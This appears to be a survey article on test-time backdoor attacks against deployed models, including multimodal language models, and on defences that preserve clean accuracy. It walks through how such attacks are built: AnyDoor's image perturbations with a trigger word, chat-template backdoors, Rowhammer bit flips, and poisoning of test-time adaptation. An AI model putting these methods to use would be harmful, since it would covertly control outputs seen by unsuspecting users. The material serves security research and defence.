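# Test-time backdoor attacks on deployed models and defences that preserve clean-data performance

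## What a test-time backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden conditional behaviour. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of an attacker's choosing when an input carries a particular pattern, word or phrase, which researchers call the trigger. Most published attacks plant the backdoor during training, by tampering with the examples from which the model learns. A test-time backdoor produces the same behaviour from a later starting point: the attacker sets it up after training, usually while the model is already in service, with no access to the training data or the training process. ("Test time" and "inference time" both mean the period in which a trained model answers new inputs.)

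Researchers have created test-time backdoors by adding a perturbation to a model's inputs, exploiting a model that keeps adjusting to the data it receives, writing hidden instructions or examples into a language model's prompt, and corrupting a model's weights (the numbers set during training) in the computer's memory. The goals and evaluation metrics for all four methods come from older backdoor attacks, which take place during training.

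### An ordinary backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). A user hires someone to train a neural network, or downloads one already trained, and accepts it if it scores well on held-out images. An attacker who trains the network therefore wants it to pass that check but give wrong outputs on inputs that carry the trigger.

Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a small trigger to the bottom right corner of each copy (a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them), changed the labels, and retrained the network on the originals and the altered copies. In one version they raised each copy's label by one, so that a 3 with the trigger was labelled 4. The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50% for one trained only on the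 original images, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the triggered digits. The attack worked even when altered copies made up only 10% of the training set.

A second experiment used photographs of US street signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted stop signs classified as speed-limit signs. The backdoored network misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square in this way. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

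A backdoored network works like two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger and then overrides the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user has specified the architecture, but training on the altered data makes one set of weights do both jobs. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that served only to detect the trigger. In a version of the street-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. The user's check doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the held-out images contain no triggers.

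### Two rates

The two aims correspond to two measurements. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a test input with correct label $y$, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $y^{*}$ for the target output, the one the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right:

$$\text{CA} = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output, leaving out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

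$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y^{*} \;\big|\; y \neq y^{*}\big]$$

In the street-sign experiment clean accuracy was 89.3% and the ASR 90.3%.

Some definitions of the ASR omit the condition after the bar. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that counts every triggered test input, whatever its true class. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines the ASR in words as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, without specifying whether inputs from the target class count. On the looser formula, a perfect classifier with no backdoor and ten equally common classes would score an ASR of 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. With two classes it would score 50%. A defence that reduces the ASR to 10% in the ten-class case may therefore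 have removed the backdoor or may have left some of it, depending on which formula its designers used.

Neither the ASR nor clean accuracy means much alone. A broken model that gives the target output for every input has an ASR of 100%, but nobody would call that a backdoor or deploy the model. The attacker wants both rates high, while the defender wants the ASR near zero and clean accuracy unchanged. Later work adds further measures.

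### Setup and activation

Every backdoor attack has two steps. Setup puts the conditional behaviour in place, and activation presents the trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of attack by when these steps happen.

A training-time backdoor is set up during training and activated during use, possibly months later. An adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misjudges it, has no separate setup, because the alteration takes effect on the same input that carries it. A test-time backdoor is set up and activated in separate steps, both during use. Lu et al. sketch a scenario in which an attacker sticks a patterned film on the camera of an AI assistant. The assistant still answers questions about what is in front of it, but when a question contains the trigger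 word, it produces a sentence the attacker chose instead.

The film is a universal perturbation, a single small change that has its intended effect when added to any image. The technique for computing it comes from research on adversarial examples. An ordinary universal perturbation misleads the model on every image as soon as the attacker applies it, so users would soon notice. The backdoor version has to leave the model's answers unchanged until the trigger appears.

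Lu and colleagues argue that separating setup from activation lets an attacker use the type of input best suited to each. Images suit setup because they offer far more room for manipulation than sentences do. Activation depends on timing, and it is much easier to type a word at the right moment than to get a robot to look at a sticker then. The separation also helps the attacker avoid detection, because anyone who tests the system between the two steps will get normal answers.

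### Four routes

The table sets out the four routes by what the attacker has to reach.

| Route | What the attacker must reach | What changes | How long the change lasts | Who supplies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | The images that enter the model, for example at the camera | The input only | As long as the perturbation stays on the inputs | A user who puts the trigger word in a question |
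| Adaptation | A shared service that updates itself on incoming data; the attacker submits inputs like any other user | The model's parameters, through its own update | The batch that the attacker's inputs share with the victims' | Victims, unknowingly: the attacker places the trigger in their surroundings or source material |
| Prompt | The text placed before the user's query | The context; the weights stay the same | As long as that text stays in the prompt | Whoever writes a query containing the trigger |
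| Weights in memory | A program running on the same machine as the model | One or more bits of the loaded weights | Every later answer from that loaded copy | Whoever submits an input with the trigger pattern, typically the attacker |

The adaptation route depends on test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives, to cope with data unlike its training data. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, consider a service that pools inputs from many users into batches, updates the model on each batch and then answers that same batch. The attacker's inputs must be in the same batch as the triggered ones. Only one update separates setup from activation, so this case fits the timing scheme least well. The two steps are distinguished mainly by arriving in different inputs from different people.

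Attacks through memory usually use Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with an ordinary user account on the same cloud or edge machine as the model. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that flipping a single bit is enough to insert a backdoor in models that store their weights at full precision. In the attack carried out in *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026), the service loads a clean model from storage, the attacker corrupts the loaded copy before it answers its first query, and the backdoor persists after the intrusion, through all the answers that follow.

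The table lists the access an attacker needs to make a change, but three of the routes also require considerable knowledge of the model. Lu et al. compute their perturbation by repeated gradient steps, which requires a copy of the model. Nguyen and Nguyen assume the attacker has the original model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. Roy et al. assume full knowledge of the network, which they justify by the number of models in public repositories. An attacker with "no access to the training data" may therefore still know a lot about the model. The prompt route requires less knowledge, because an attacker who can place text in front of a model does not need its weights. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran prompt-based attacks on three closed models as well as six open ones.

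### Why the training data holds no clue

A common defence against ordinary backdoors is to search the training set for poisoned examples, such as images with an odd patch or labels that do not match. This search cannot find a test-time backdoor, because the attacker leaves the training data and training process untouched and introduces the backdoor only after the model is released. Inspecting the trained model before release fails for the same reason.

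Roy and colleagues go further and write that attacks on weights in memory leave no forensic trace. That is true of the training data, but it is too strong if it means there is never anything to find. While the backdoor is in place, the weights in memory differ from those the developer released, and comparing the two would show the difference. The other routes leave traces too. The perturbation is in the incoming images, the hidden instruction is in the prompt, and the attacker's inputs are in the batch that the model adapts to. A defender has to look in those places while the model is running.

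Backdoors in chat templates are a borderline case. A chat template is a small program, distributed with a language model, that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who downloads a model file, rewrites its template and uploads the file again. Each time the model runs, the altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it finds one, adds a hidden instruction to the prompt. The attacker never changes the training data or the weights, but does set up the attack before the victim installs the model. Because the template is part of the file, the backdoor also survives a restart, unlike an instruction typed into a running system. The attack is therefore a test-time backdoor if "test time" means any time after training, but not if it means only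 while the model is in use. Since the template changes only the prompt, it makes most sense to group this attack with those that work through the prompt. Here too, inspecting the training data would not help a defender, but reading the template would.

### A disputed name

Some researchers would not call any of this a backdoor. Abad and colleagues define backdoor attacks as "training-time attacks that add hidden behavior to the model". Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an exploit that the attacker embeds during training and later invokes with a trigger, and they classify attacks that act only during use as evasion. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. But elsewhere in the taxonomy it accepts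 backdoors that an attacker mounts through source code or model parameters, so its definition is less strict than that sentence implies.

Others draw the boundary more widely, though in different places. Li and colleagues divide backdoors into those injected at the training stage and those injected at the inference stage, and count their own bit flip among the latter. *BadTemplate* also recognises a test-time kind, but defines it as a prompt-based method, which would leave out the other three routes. Abbasi and colleagues' category for injection at inference includes the perturbation attack of Lu's group, but also attacks in which the attacker has poisoned the model in training and only generates a new trigger for each input. By the timing test, those are training-time backdoors. Nguyen and Nguyen use the term "adversarial attacks" in their title, but claim in the text to induce "backdoor-like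 behavior" in clean models.

The narrow definition gives the strongest grounds for excluding the perturbation route. Removing the film from the camera leaves the model exactly as it was, so it is questionable whether the model ever had a backdoor. The grounds for excluding the memory route are weakest, because the attacker ends up with altered weights that respond to a trigger, as in BadNets, and only the time of the alteration differs. For someone trying to protect a system, the choice of definition mostly affects how they search for relevant work. That work may appear under backdoors, trojans, adversarial attacks, evasion, prompt injection or fault injection, and a review of backdoor defences that uses the narrow definition need not cover attacks that begin after training.

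In the defence literature, "test-time backdoor defence" usually means a defence that runs while the model is in use, against a backdoor planted in training, rather than a defence against test-time backdoors. For example, *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) takes a batch of incoming images, some with triggers and some without, identifies the ones with triggers, and then removes the neurons that the backdoor relies on. The paper tests this method against seven attacks, including BadNets, all of which plant the backdoor during training. It is doubtful how much of such a method would carry over to test-time backdoors, because if an attacker has only stuck a film on a camera or added a line to a prompt, training has left no backdoor neurons to remove.

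## Setting the backdoor with one image perturbation

The pattern on the camera film comes from AnyDoor, an attack that Lu and colleagues published in February 2024. It works on multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. The attacker adds the same pattern to every image. It has to leave ordinary answers unchanged and produce the attacker's sentence when a question contains the trigger word.

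### Two losses

Write $f(v, q)$ for the model's answer to image $v$ and question $q$, $A(v)$ for the image with the pattern on it, $T(q)$ for the question with the trigger word, and $y^{*}$ for the attacker's sentence. Ideally the pattern would satisfy two conditions for every image and every question:

$$f(A(v), q) = f(v, q), \qquad f(A(v), T(q)) = y^{*}$$

No real pattern is likely to manage this everywhere, so the attacker takes $K$ sample pairs of images and questions and minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

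$$\min_{A} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\, w_1\, L\big(f(A(v_k), T(q_k)),\, y^{*}\big) \;+\; w_2\, L\big(f(A(v_k), q_k),\, f(v_k, q_k)\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the loss that developers use to train such models, which falls as the model gives the target text a higher probability. The term weighted by $w_1$ rewards the attacker's sentence when the trigger is present, and the term weighted by $w_2$ rewards the ordinary answer when the trigger is absent. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be a pattern that produces the attacker's sentence for every question.

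In this work, an answer counts as "normal" if it matches what the model wrote for the clean image, whether or not that was correct. The attacker therefore needs some images and questions but no correct answers.

To find the pattern, Lu and colleagues run each batch of pairs through the model with and without the trigger, add up the losses, and compute how to change each pixel of the pattern to reduce the total. They repeat this for 500 steps, keeping the pattern within a size limit. Because all the pairs share one pattern, it has to work across images. Their main runs used 40 or 80 pairs, and they tested each pattern on 200 others.

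The pattern has to encode both a sentence and the condition for producing it, and an image has more than enough colour values for that. The team's code repository, *AnyDoor*, on Sea AI Lab's GitHub account (sail-sg), uses images 336 pixels square, which gives the attacker 338,688 colour values to shift slightly. A question has perhaps a few dozen characters, enough for a trigger word but not much more.

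The trigger and the target sentence are both inputs to the objective, and the pattern is the only thing it solves for. An attacker who wants a different word or a different sentence just runs the optimisation again and swaps the pattern. A defender who has discovered the trigger and blocked it may therefore gain little. (If the pattern is on a physical film, the attacker does have to get back to the camera.)

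### Three shapes

Lu and colleagues attacked four open models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. They ran most of their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They used three datasets of images and questions. VQAv2 has photographs with questions written by people, and SVIT has photographs with reasoning questions written by GPT-4. For the third, the team generated images with DALL-E from photo captions and had ChatGPT write the questions.

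The attack was tested with three shapes of pattern. The pixel attack spreads noise over the whole image and changes each colour value by at most 32 steps on a scale of 255 by default. The corner attack puts a square patch in each corner, 32 pixels wide by default. The border attack puts a frame around the edge, 6 pixels wide by default. Patches and frames are limited in area instead of strength. The four patches cover 3.6% of the image and the frame covers 7.0%.

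The first number in each cell below is the ASR in per cent, counting only exact matches to the attacker's sentence. The second is a similarity score for answers to questions without the trigger, where 100 means the wording did not change. All the patterns were computed from 40 pairs.

| Shape and default limit | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 32/255 | 52.5 / 34.3 | 61.5 / 32.6 | 72.5 / 48.9 |
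| Corners, 32 pixels | 3.0 / 60.1 | 65.0 / 33.7 | 85.0 / 50.7 |
| Border, 6 pixels | 89.5 / 45.1 | 95.0 / 41.4 | 95.5 / 46.6 |

The border attack had the highest success rate on all three datasets. The corner patches almost always failed on VQAv2, but widening them to 48 pixels raised their success rate to 87.5%. The pixel attack on VQAv2 reached 84.0% with a limit of 48/255 and 80 pairs.

Larger patches and more data did not reliably increase the attack's success, though. Widening the patches further, from 48 to 56 pixels, cut success on VQAv2 from 87.5% to 74.0%. Using 80 pairs instead of 40 for the 48-pixel patches cut success on SVIT from 96.0% to 70.0%. These swings are so large that a single figure may depend as much on one run of the optimiser as on the perturbation's shape. On the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the border attack's success on VQAv2 stayed at 89.5%, while that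 of the pixel attack at 48/255 dropped from 56.5% to 45.0%.

### Answers without the trigger

The similarity score in the table is BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Lu and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves "benign accuracy". Measuring clean accuracy would have settled this, but it is hard to tell from BLEU. A score of 45 shows that the wording changed a good deal, but a model can give the same answer in other words, and BLEU does not measure whether either answer was correct. A second score, based on the longest sequence of words two answers share, was more favourable, at 61 to 76 for the border attack.

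The results for InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 are easier to interpret because these models give very short answers on VQAv2, which let the team count exact matches. With a shorter target phrase, the border attack succeeded on 70.5% of triggered questions for InstructBLIP and 42.5% for BLIP-2. Without the trigger, 73.0% and 60.5% of their answers matched the reference. The pattern alone seems to have changed more than a quarter of InstructBLIP's ordinary answers and about two fifths of BLIP-2's. MiniGPT-4 did worse still, with 43.0% success and a BLEU score of 12.5.

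A backdoor that changes this many ordinary answers is not very well hidden. The highest BLEU score in the table, 60.1, is for the corner attack that failed. The paper also shows an example in which the model answered a question without the trigger with the attacker's sentence, but does not report how often this happens.

### Varying the weights, trigger and target

Lu and colleagues used the border attack for these tests. On VQAv2, doubling $w_1$ raised success from 89.5% to 92.5% and lowered BLEU from 45.1 to 33.2, as expected. In the paper's table, doubling $w_2$ lowered both numbers, to 86.0% and 39.4, although the text reports the expected rise in BLEU. Varying the two weights at random during the optimisation gave 93.0% and 46.8. Using more data improved both measures the most, with 200 pairs giving 96.5% success and a BLEU of 56.0.

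The default trigger was the word SUDO in capitals. When the team typed it in lower case, the same pattern still worked on 59.5% of VQAv2 questions, 78.0% of those about DALL-E images and 90.5% of those in SVIT. They present this as flexibility, but it also means that the pattern works with words the attacker did not choose, so a user might set it off by accident.

When the trigger was placed at a random point in the question, success stayed fairly high, between 73.5% and 92.0%, but BLEU for ordinary answers fell to 16.8 on the DALL-E images and 7.8 on SVIT. Scores that low mean the answers shared little wording with the ones the model gave before. The paper's discussion leaves out this drop.

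The choice of target mattered more. Across ten random pairings of trigger and target, average success was 65.1% on VQAv2 and about 90% on the other two datasets. But when the target was a function call that would delete a user's account, success was 46.5% on VQAv2 and zero on the other two. The team attributes this to the 500-step limit and suggests running the optimisation for longer. Still, the attack was weakest on the target that matters most for an assistant that can use tools, because a function call can do damage directly.

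### Cropping, resizing and noise

Images are often processed before they reach a model, which might destroy the pattern. Lu and colleagues tested the border attack against cropping, resizing and rescaling, which made little difference. Success was 90.5% on both VQAv2 and SVIT, and 95.5% on the DALL-E images. It is a little surprising that a frame 6 pixels wide survives cropping, but presumably the crops left part of it in place or came before the team added it. They also tested random noise, which had a larger effect, cutting success to 74.0% on VQAv2, 85.5% on SVIT and 45.5% on the DALL-E images. BLEU also rose from 46.6 to 56.3 on the DALL-E images, which fits the idea that the noise was masking the pattern.

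The team added the patterns to the images digitally and did not test the film on a camera, calling its demonstrations "primarily conceptual at this time". A real film would have to work despite changes in light and focus. The team also added a pattern to randomly chosen frames of a video, but shows examples instead of success rates.

### Purification and JPEG compression

Another group, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), later tested defences against AnyDoor in *SoK: The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models*. They reproduced the attack on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using DALL-E images and the default sizes for all three shapes. They then tried three ways of purifying the image before it reaches the model. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour to one of a smaller number of levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and the third method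 uses a neural network trained to restore perturbed images. They also tried a safety filter, in which a second language model checks the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful.

| Attack success rate | No defence | Bit-depth reduction | Neural restoration | JPEG | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 15% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Border | 20% | 17.5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole image | 96% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

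Every method reduced the attack's success for every shape, and JPEG compression worked best of the three kinds of purification. It was also the fastest, taking less than a hundredth of a second per image, compared with about half a second for neural restoration and one to three seconds for a filter that uses a language model.

The undefended success rates in the first column, however, differ from the original results. On the same kind of images, Lu and colleagues had success rates of 85.0% for the corners, 95.5% for the border and 72.5% for the whole image. In the reproduction, the whole-image attack was the most successful instead of the least, and the other two seldom worked even without a defence. The larger model does not explain this, since the border attack did equally well on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 in the original tests. The strong evidence for JPEG is therefore the fall from 96%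 to zero for whole-image noise. The evidence is weaker for the border attack, the most successful in the original work, because the reproduced version already failed four times out of five without JPEG. Neural restoration and bit-depth reduction hardly affected even that version.

JPEG compression was also a much better defence than the changes in AnyDoor's own corruption tests. One likely reason is that compression removes fine detail from the pattern, whereas cropping and resizing leave most of its structure intact and random noise only adds to it. But the two sets of tests are not directly comparable, because AnyDoor's did not include JPEG and used a border attack that worked about nine times in ten.

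Sun and colleagues did not report how purification affects ordinary answers in this experiment. They count a defence as effective if it lowers the success rate and brings it below 5%, so a method that ruined every answer would pass. A different experiment in the same paper suggests that JPEG may reduce accuracy only slightly. In that experiment, the model matched photographs to captions with 77.9% accuracy on clean images and 28.8% on attacked ones. Applying JPEG to the attacked images raised accuracy to 78.3%. However, that attack used much fainter noise, and matching captions is a different task from answering questions.

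The loss in clean-data performance also depends on how much compression the defence needs. *BadDet+* (2026) describes a training-time backdoor in object detectors, models that find and label the objects in an image. JPEG compression weakened the backdoor only modestly, and mainly at settings strong enough to harm detection on clean images. The model had learned the trigger during training, so the result does not carry over directly to AnyDoor, but it does show that weakening a backdoor with JPEG can require settings that reduce clean-data performance.

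A more serious gap is that none of these tests used a pattern optimised to survive compression. Sun and colleagues formulate the problem of an attacker who knows about the purifier and optimises through it, but their experiments approximate this by pairing existing attacks with existing defences. The AnyDoor patterns were made for images that would not be compressed. An adaptive attacker would include the compression step in the objective and look for a pattern that still works afterwards. It is unknown whether this would succeed against JPEG, or how visible the pattern would have to be. The closest step in the original attack randomly distorts the images' frequencies during optimisation, which is not the same as compressing them.

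The same paper gives some reason to doubt that the zeros would hold. JPEG compression was less effective against image noise that gets a model to obey harmful requests. With noise of 32/255, the limit used for the whole-image backdoor, it reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 25%. Some of those requests might have worked without any noise, and the model was MiniGPT-4 instead of LLaVA-1.5. Even so, compression does not necessarily disable every image attack of this strength.

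The safety filter's perfect score depends on the target sentence. AnyDoor's default target is a threat to destroy the world, which is easy for a filter to recognise. The filter checks for a list of categories such as violence, fraud and financial advice, and a target sentence recommending a particular phone would not fall into any of them.

### Later attacks that depend on the prompt

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, use a target of that kind. In AnyDoor's main scenario, a malicious user types the trigger. In this attack, the attacker posts an altered photograph online, and an ordinary user downloads it and shows it to a chatbot. The chatbot answers normally until the user asks about a certain topic, such as which phone to buy, then recommends the attacker's choice. The other targets in the experiments were a car, a political party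 and a stock.

The objective again has two parts. One rewards a normal answer to the user's first question about the image, and the other rewards the attacker's message when the topic comes up later. This is possible because the image usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation. Since the attacker cannot know when the user will raise the topic, Schlarmann and Hein vary the conversation's length during optimisation, up to eight turns. The attack still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns and when the questions were reworded.

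Their test is stricter than AnyDoor's in that an attempt counts as a success only if the message appears when the topic comes up and has not leaked into any earlier answer, so one number covers both attack success and normal behaviour. The noise is also much fainter, at most 8/255, a quarter of AnyDoor's default. In exchange, the attacker has to optimise the noise for each photograph separately instead of reusing it across images, although one popular photograph could reach many people. They also tested newer models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, all open and with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

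Both attacks require a copy of the model or of a closely related one, since Schlarmann and Hein found that their images also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they had used. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a model can do so with less access. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) compute a universal perturbation using only the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into something the language model can process. The perturbation transfers to other models with the same encoder, even when their language models differ. But because they compute it without any text, they cannot tie its effect to a trigger word, so a backdoor like AnyDoor needs the language model as well.

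Like AnyDoor, *Under the Skin* (2026) constructs a trigger while the model is in use, for instance in images when the original trigger was in text. But it only gives an attacker a new way to activate a backdoor that someone has already planted, whereas AnyDoor sets one up.

The same technique can also protect people. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) alter photographs so that a model refuses questions that would invade someone's privacy but still answers legitimate ones. Earlier protections made the model refuse every question about the image. With the new method, models rejected over 90% of the harmful questions and allowed over 90% of the legitimate ones. No single trigger word marks a harmful question, so the perturbation's effect has to depend on what the user is asking for. When a photograph is protected this way, compression that removes the perturbation would be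 an attack on the protection.

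## Setting the backdoor through the model's own adaptation

AnyDoor alters every image that reaches the model but leaves the model unchanged. If a service keeps updating its model on whatever users send, an attacker can instead influence the model without altering anyone else's images. Nguyen and Nguyen published such an attack in May 2026. It exploits the same calculation that helps the model cope with unfamiliar data, so it needs no bug in the service.

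### How a model adapts

A classifier trained on clear photographs does badly on foggy or grainy ones, and test-time adaptation is meant to correct this without labels. One widely used method is TENT (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020).

TENT relies on batch normalisation, a type of layer found in many image classifiers. Inside the network, an image becomes a set of channels, each of which responds to some feature. A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel so that its values have a standard average and spread. Write $h_i$ for the value of input $i$ in one channel, in a batch of $m$ inputs. The layer computes

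$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} h_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(h_k-\mu)^2, \qquad z_i = \frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

and passes on $\gamma z_i + \beta$. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are parameters that the network learned in training, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

An ordinary deployed model does not compute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from incoming data. It uses values saved from training, so its answer to one input does not depend on the others. But if fog lowers the contrast of every image, the saved values no longer fit. TENT discards them and proceeds as follows:

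1. A batch of inputs arrives, perhaps from several users.
2. As the batch passes through the network, each normalisation layer computes a new mean and variance from it.
3. The network gives each input a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$, and TENT computes the entropy of these predictions, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when the model is confident.
4. TENT changes the scale and shift parameters a little to reduce the average entropy, with a step size $\eta$: $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$ and $\beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\beta$. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
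5. The service returns its predictions.

By default, the predictions in step 5 are the ones from step 3, so the new scale and shift first affect the next batch. A service can also run the batch again through the updated model, which takes more computation. The new mean and variance affect the current batch either way.

Entropy can substitute for labels because confident predictions are more often correct. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, the unadapted model got 40.8% of the images wrong. Recomputing the normalisation mean and variance accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the error to 17.3%, and full TENT cut it to 14.3%. But TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits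 was tested on house numbers.

### Why one user's input changes another's answer

The mean and variance depend on every input in the batch. If an attacker controls 10 of 200 inputs and raises the value of each by two standard deviations in one channel, the channel's mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation and its standard deviation grows by about 9%. Another user's input that the attacker did not alter, and whose value equals the old mean, is then normalised to about −0.09 instead of 0.

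A change of that size in one channel has little effect, but the attacker can affect many channels at once, and each layer passes its altered values to the next. The attacker can also compute which changes to the malicious images would push the other user's answer toward the one the attacker wants.

An attacker can also influence the scale and shift parameters, because TENT updates them to reduce entropy over a batch that includes the attacker's inputs. These changes can persist into later batches, whereas the mean and variance are recomputed for each batch. Attacks on predictions in the same batch seem to work mainly through the mean and variance. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) left the parameter update out of most of their attack calculations and found the attacks about as effective as when they included it, or more so.

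### Attacks without a trigger

Wu's group called their method the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). In its main version, the attacker picks one input from another user and a wrong label for it, then computes malicious images that make the adapted model give the input that label. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read every input in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

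On ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model give the attacker's label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods it used. On CIFAR-10-C, the attacker needed 40 malicious images to succeed in at least 82.9% of trials. The malicious images could have any pixel values, so many would have looked strange to a person. When the team limited changes in pixel values to 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale, the attacker needed 32 images to succeed almost every time on ImageNet-C.

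DIA has no trigger, because the attacker chooses a particular input in advance. But one version has a two-part objective much like AnyDoor's, with an added loss that rewards correct answers to the other users' inputs. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images and a model that only recomputed its mean and variance, a small weight on this loss held the drop in the other users' accuracy to about 2 percentage points. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time, down from 92.8% without the added loss.

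*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks meant only to lower a model's accuracy. The attacker knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the training set, but never sees the model's parameters or outputs. When an attack requires gradients, the attacker computes them on a separate model trained on that similar data.

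In one experiment, ten poisoned images cut a model's accuracy on uncorrupted photographs in 100 classes from 76.20% to 41.83%. The paper's introduction attributes this drop to an adaptation method called TTT, but the detailed results show it for DUA, which keeps a running average of the mean and variance and updates it one image at a time. Poisoning DUA takes no optimisation, since the attacker only adds random noise to ordinary images.

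DUA carries its average over from one image to the next, so the damage outlasts the poisoned inputs, but it is not permanent. In a test on blurred images, 500 ordinary inputs brought accuracy back to about 66%, the normal level for that model, whether the attacker had sent 50 poisoned images or 500.

### How much access an attacker has

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that this work may have overstated the danger by giving the attacker too much access. DIA assumes that the attacker can see a cloud service's model as it updates and read other users' queries, neither of which is normally possible. Su's group also criticised Cong's for injecting all the poison before ordinary use began. This criticism is not quite fair, because Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mixed poisoned and ordinary inputs, though the effects were smaller.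 When each input had a one-in-five chance of being poisoned, the accuracy of a model using TENT fell by 2.9 to 11.6 percentage points.

In RTTDP, an attack proposed by Su's group, the attacker starts with only the initial model. After each query, the attacker trains a local copy to match the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs, then uses that copy to compute the next malicious images. The attacker also keeps the internal features of the malicious images close to those of ordinary images, so that whatever harms predictions on the malicious images is likely to harm predictions on ordinary ones too.

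The results only partly support the objection. Under the stricter rules, an adjusted version of DIA raised the average error of seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C only from 18.3% to 20.1%. But one of the new attacks raised TENT's error from 19.7% to 73.9%. It raised the error of ROID, a more elaborate method, only from 16.4% to 17.0%. ROID's result fits Su and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation is more robust than people had believed, but TENT's does not.

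To lower overall accuracy, DIA needs the correct labels of other users' inputs, which nobody has while the model is in use. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, replaced those labels with the model's own predictions and found that DIA almost stopped working. For a model that recomputes its mean and variance, the attack raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 20.0% to 34.1% with the correct labels, but only to 21.0% with the predicted ones.

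They then designed the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), which needs no labels. It pushes the internal features of other users' inputs away from the centre of their predicted class and towards the average of all classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. This raised the error to 38.9%, higher than DIA achieved with the correct labels. In their main test, the attacker still had the model's current parameters. In a separate test with only the initial parameters, the error under FCA was 36.0%.

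| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Reads other users' inputs | Needs their correct labels | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA (Wu and colleagues) | Current parameters | Yes, in the main tests | For some aims | Change one chosen answer, or lower accuracy |
| Cong and colleagues | Adaptation method and similar training data | No | No | Lower accuracy |
| RTTDP (Su and colleagues) | Initial parameters and answers to the attacker's own queries | No | No | Lower accuracy |
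| FCA (Rifat and colleagues) | Current parameters, or initial ones in a separate test | Yes | No | Lower accuracy |
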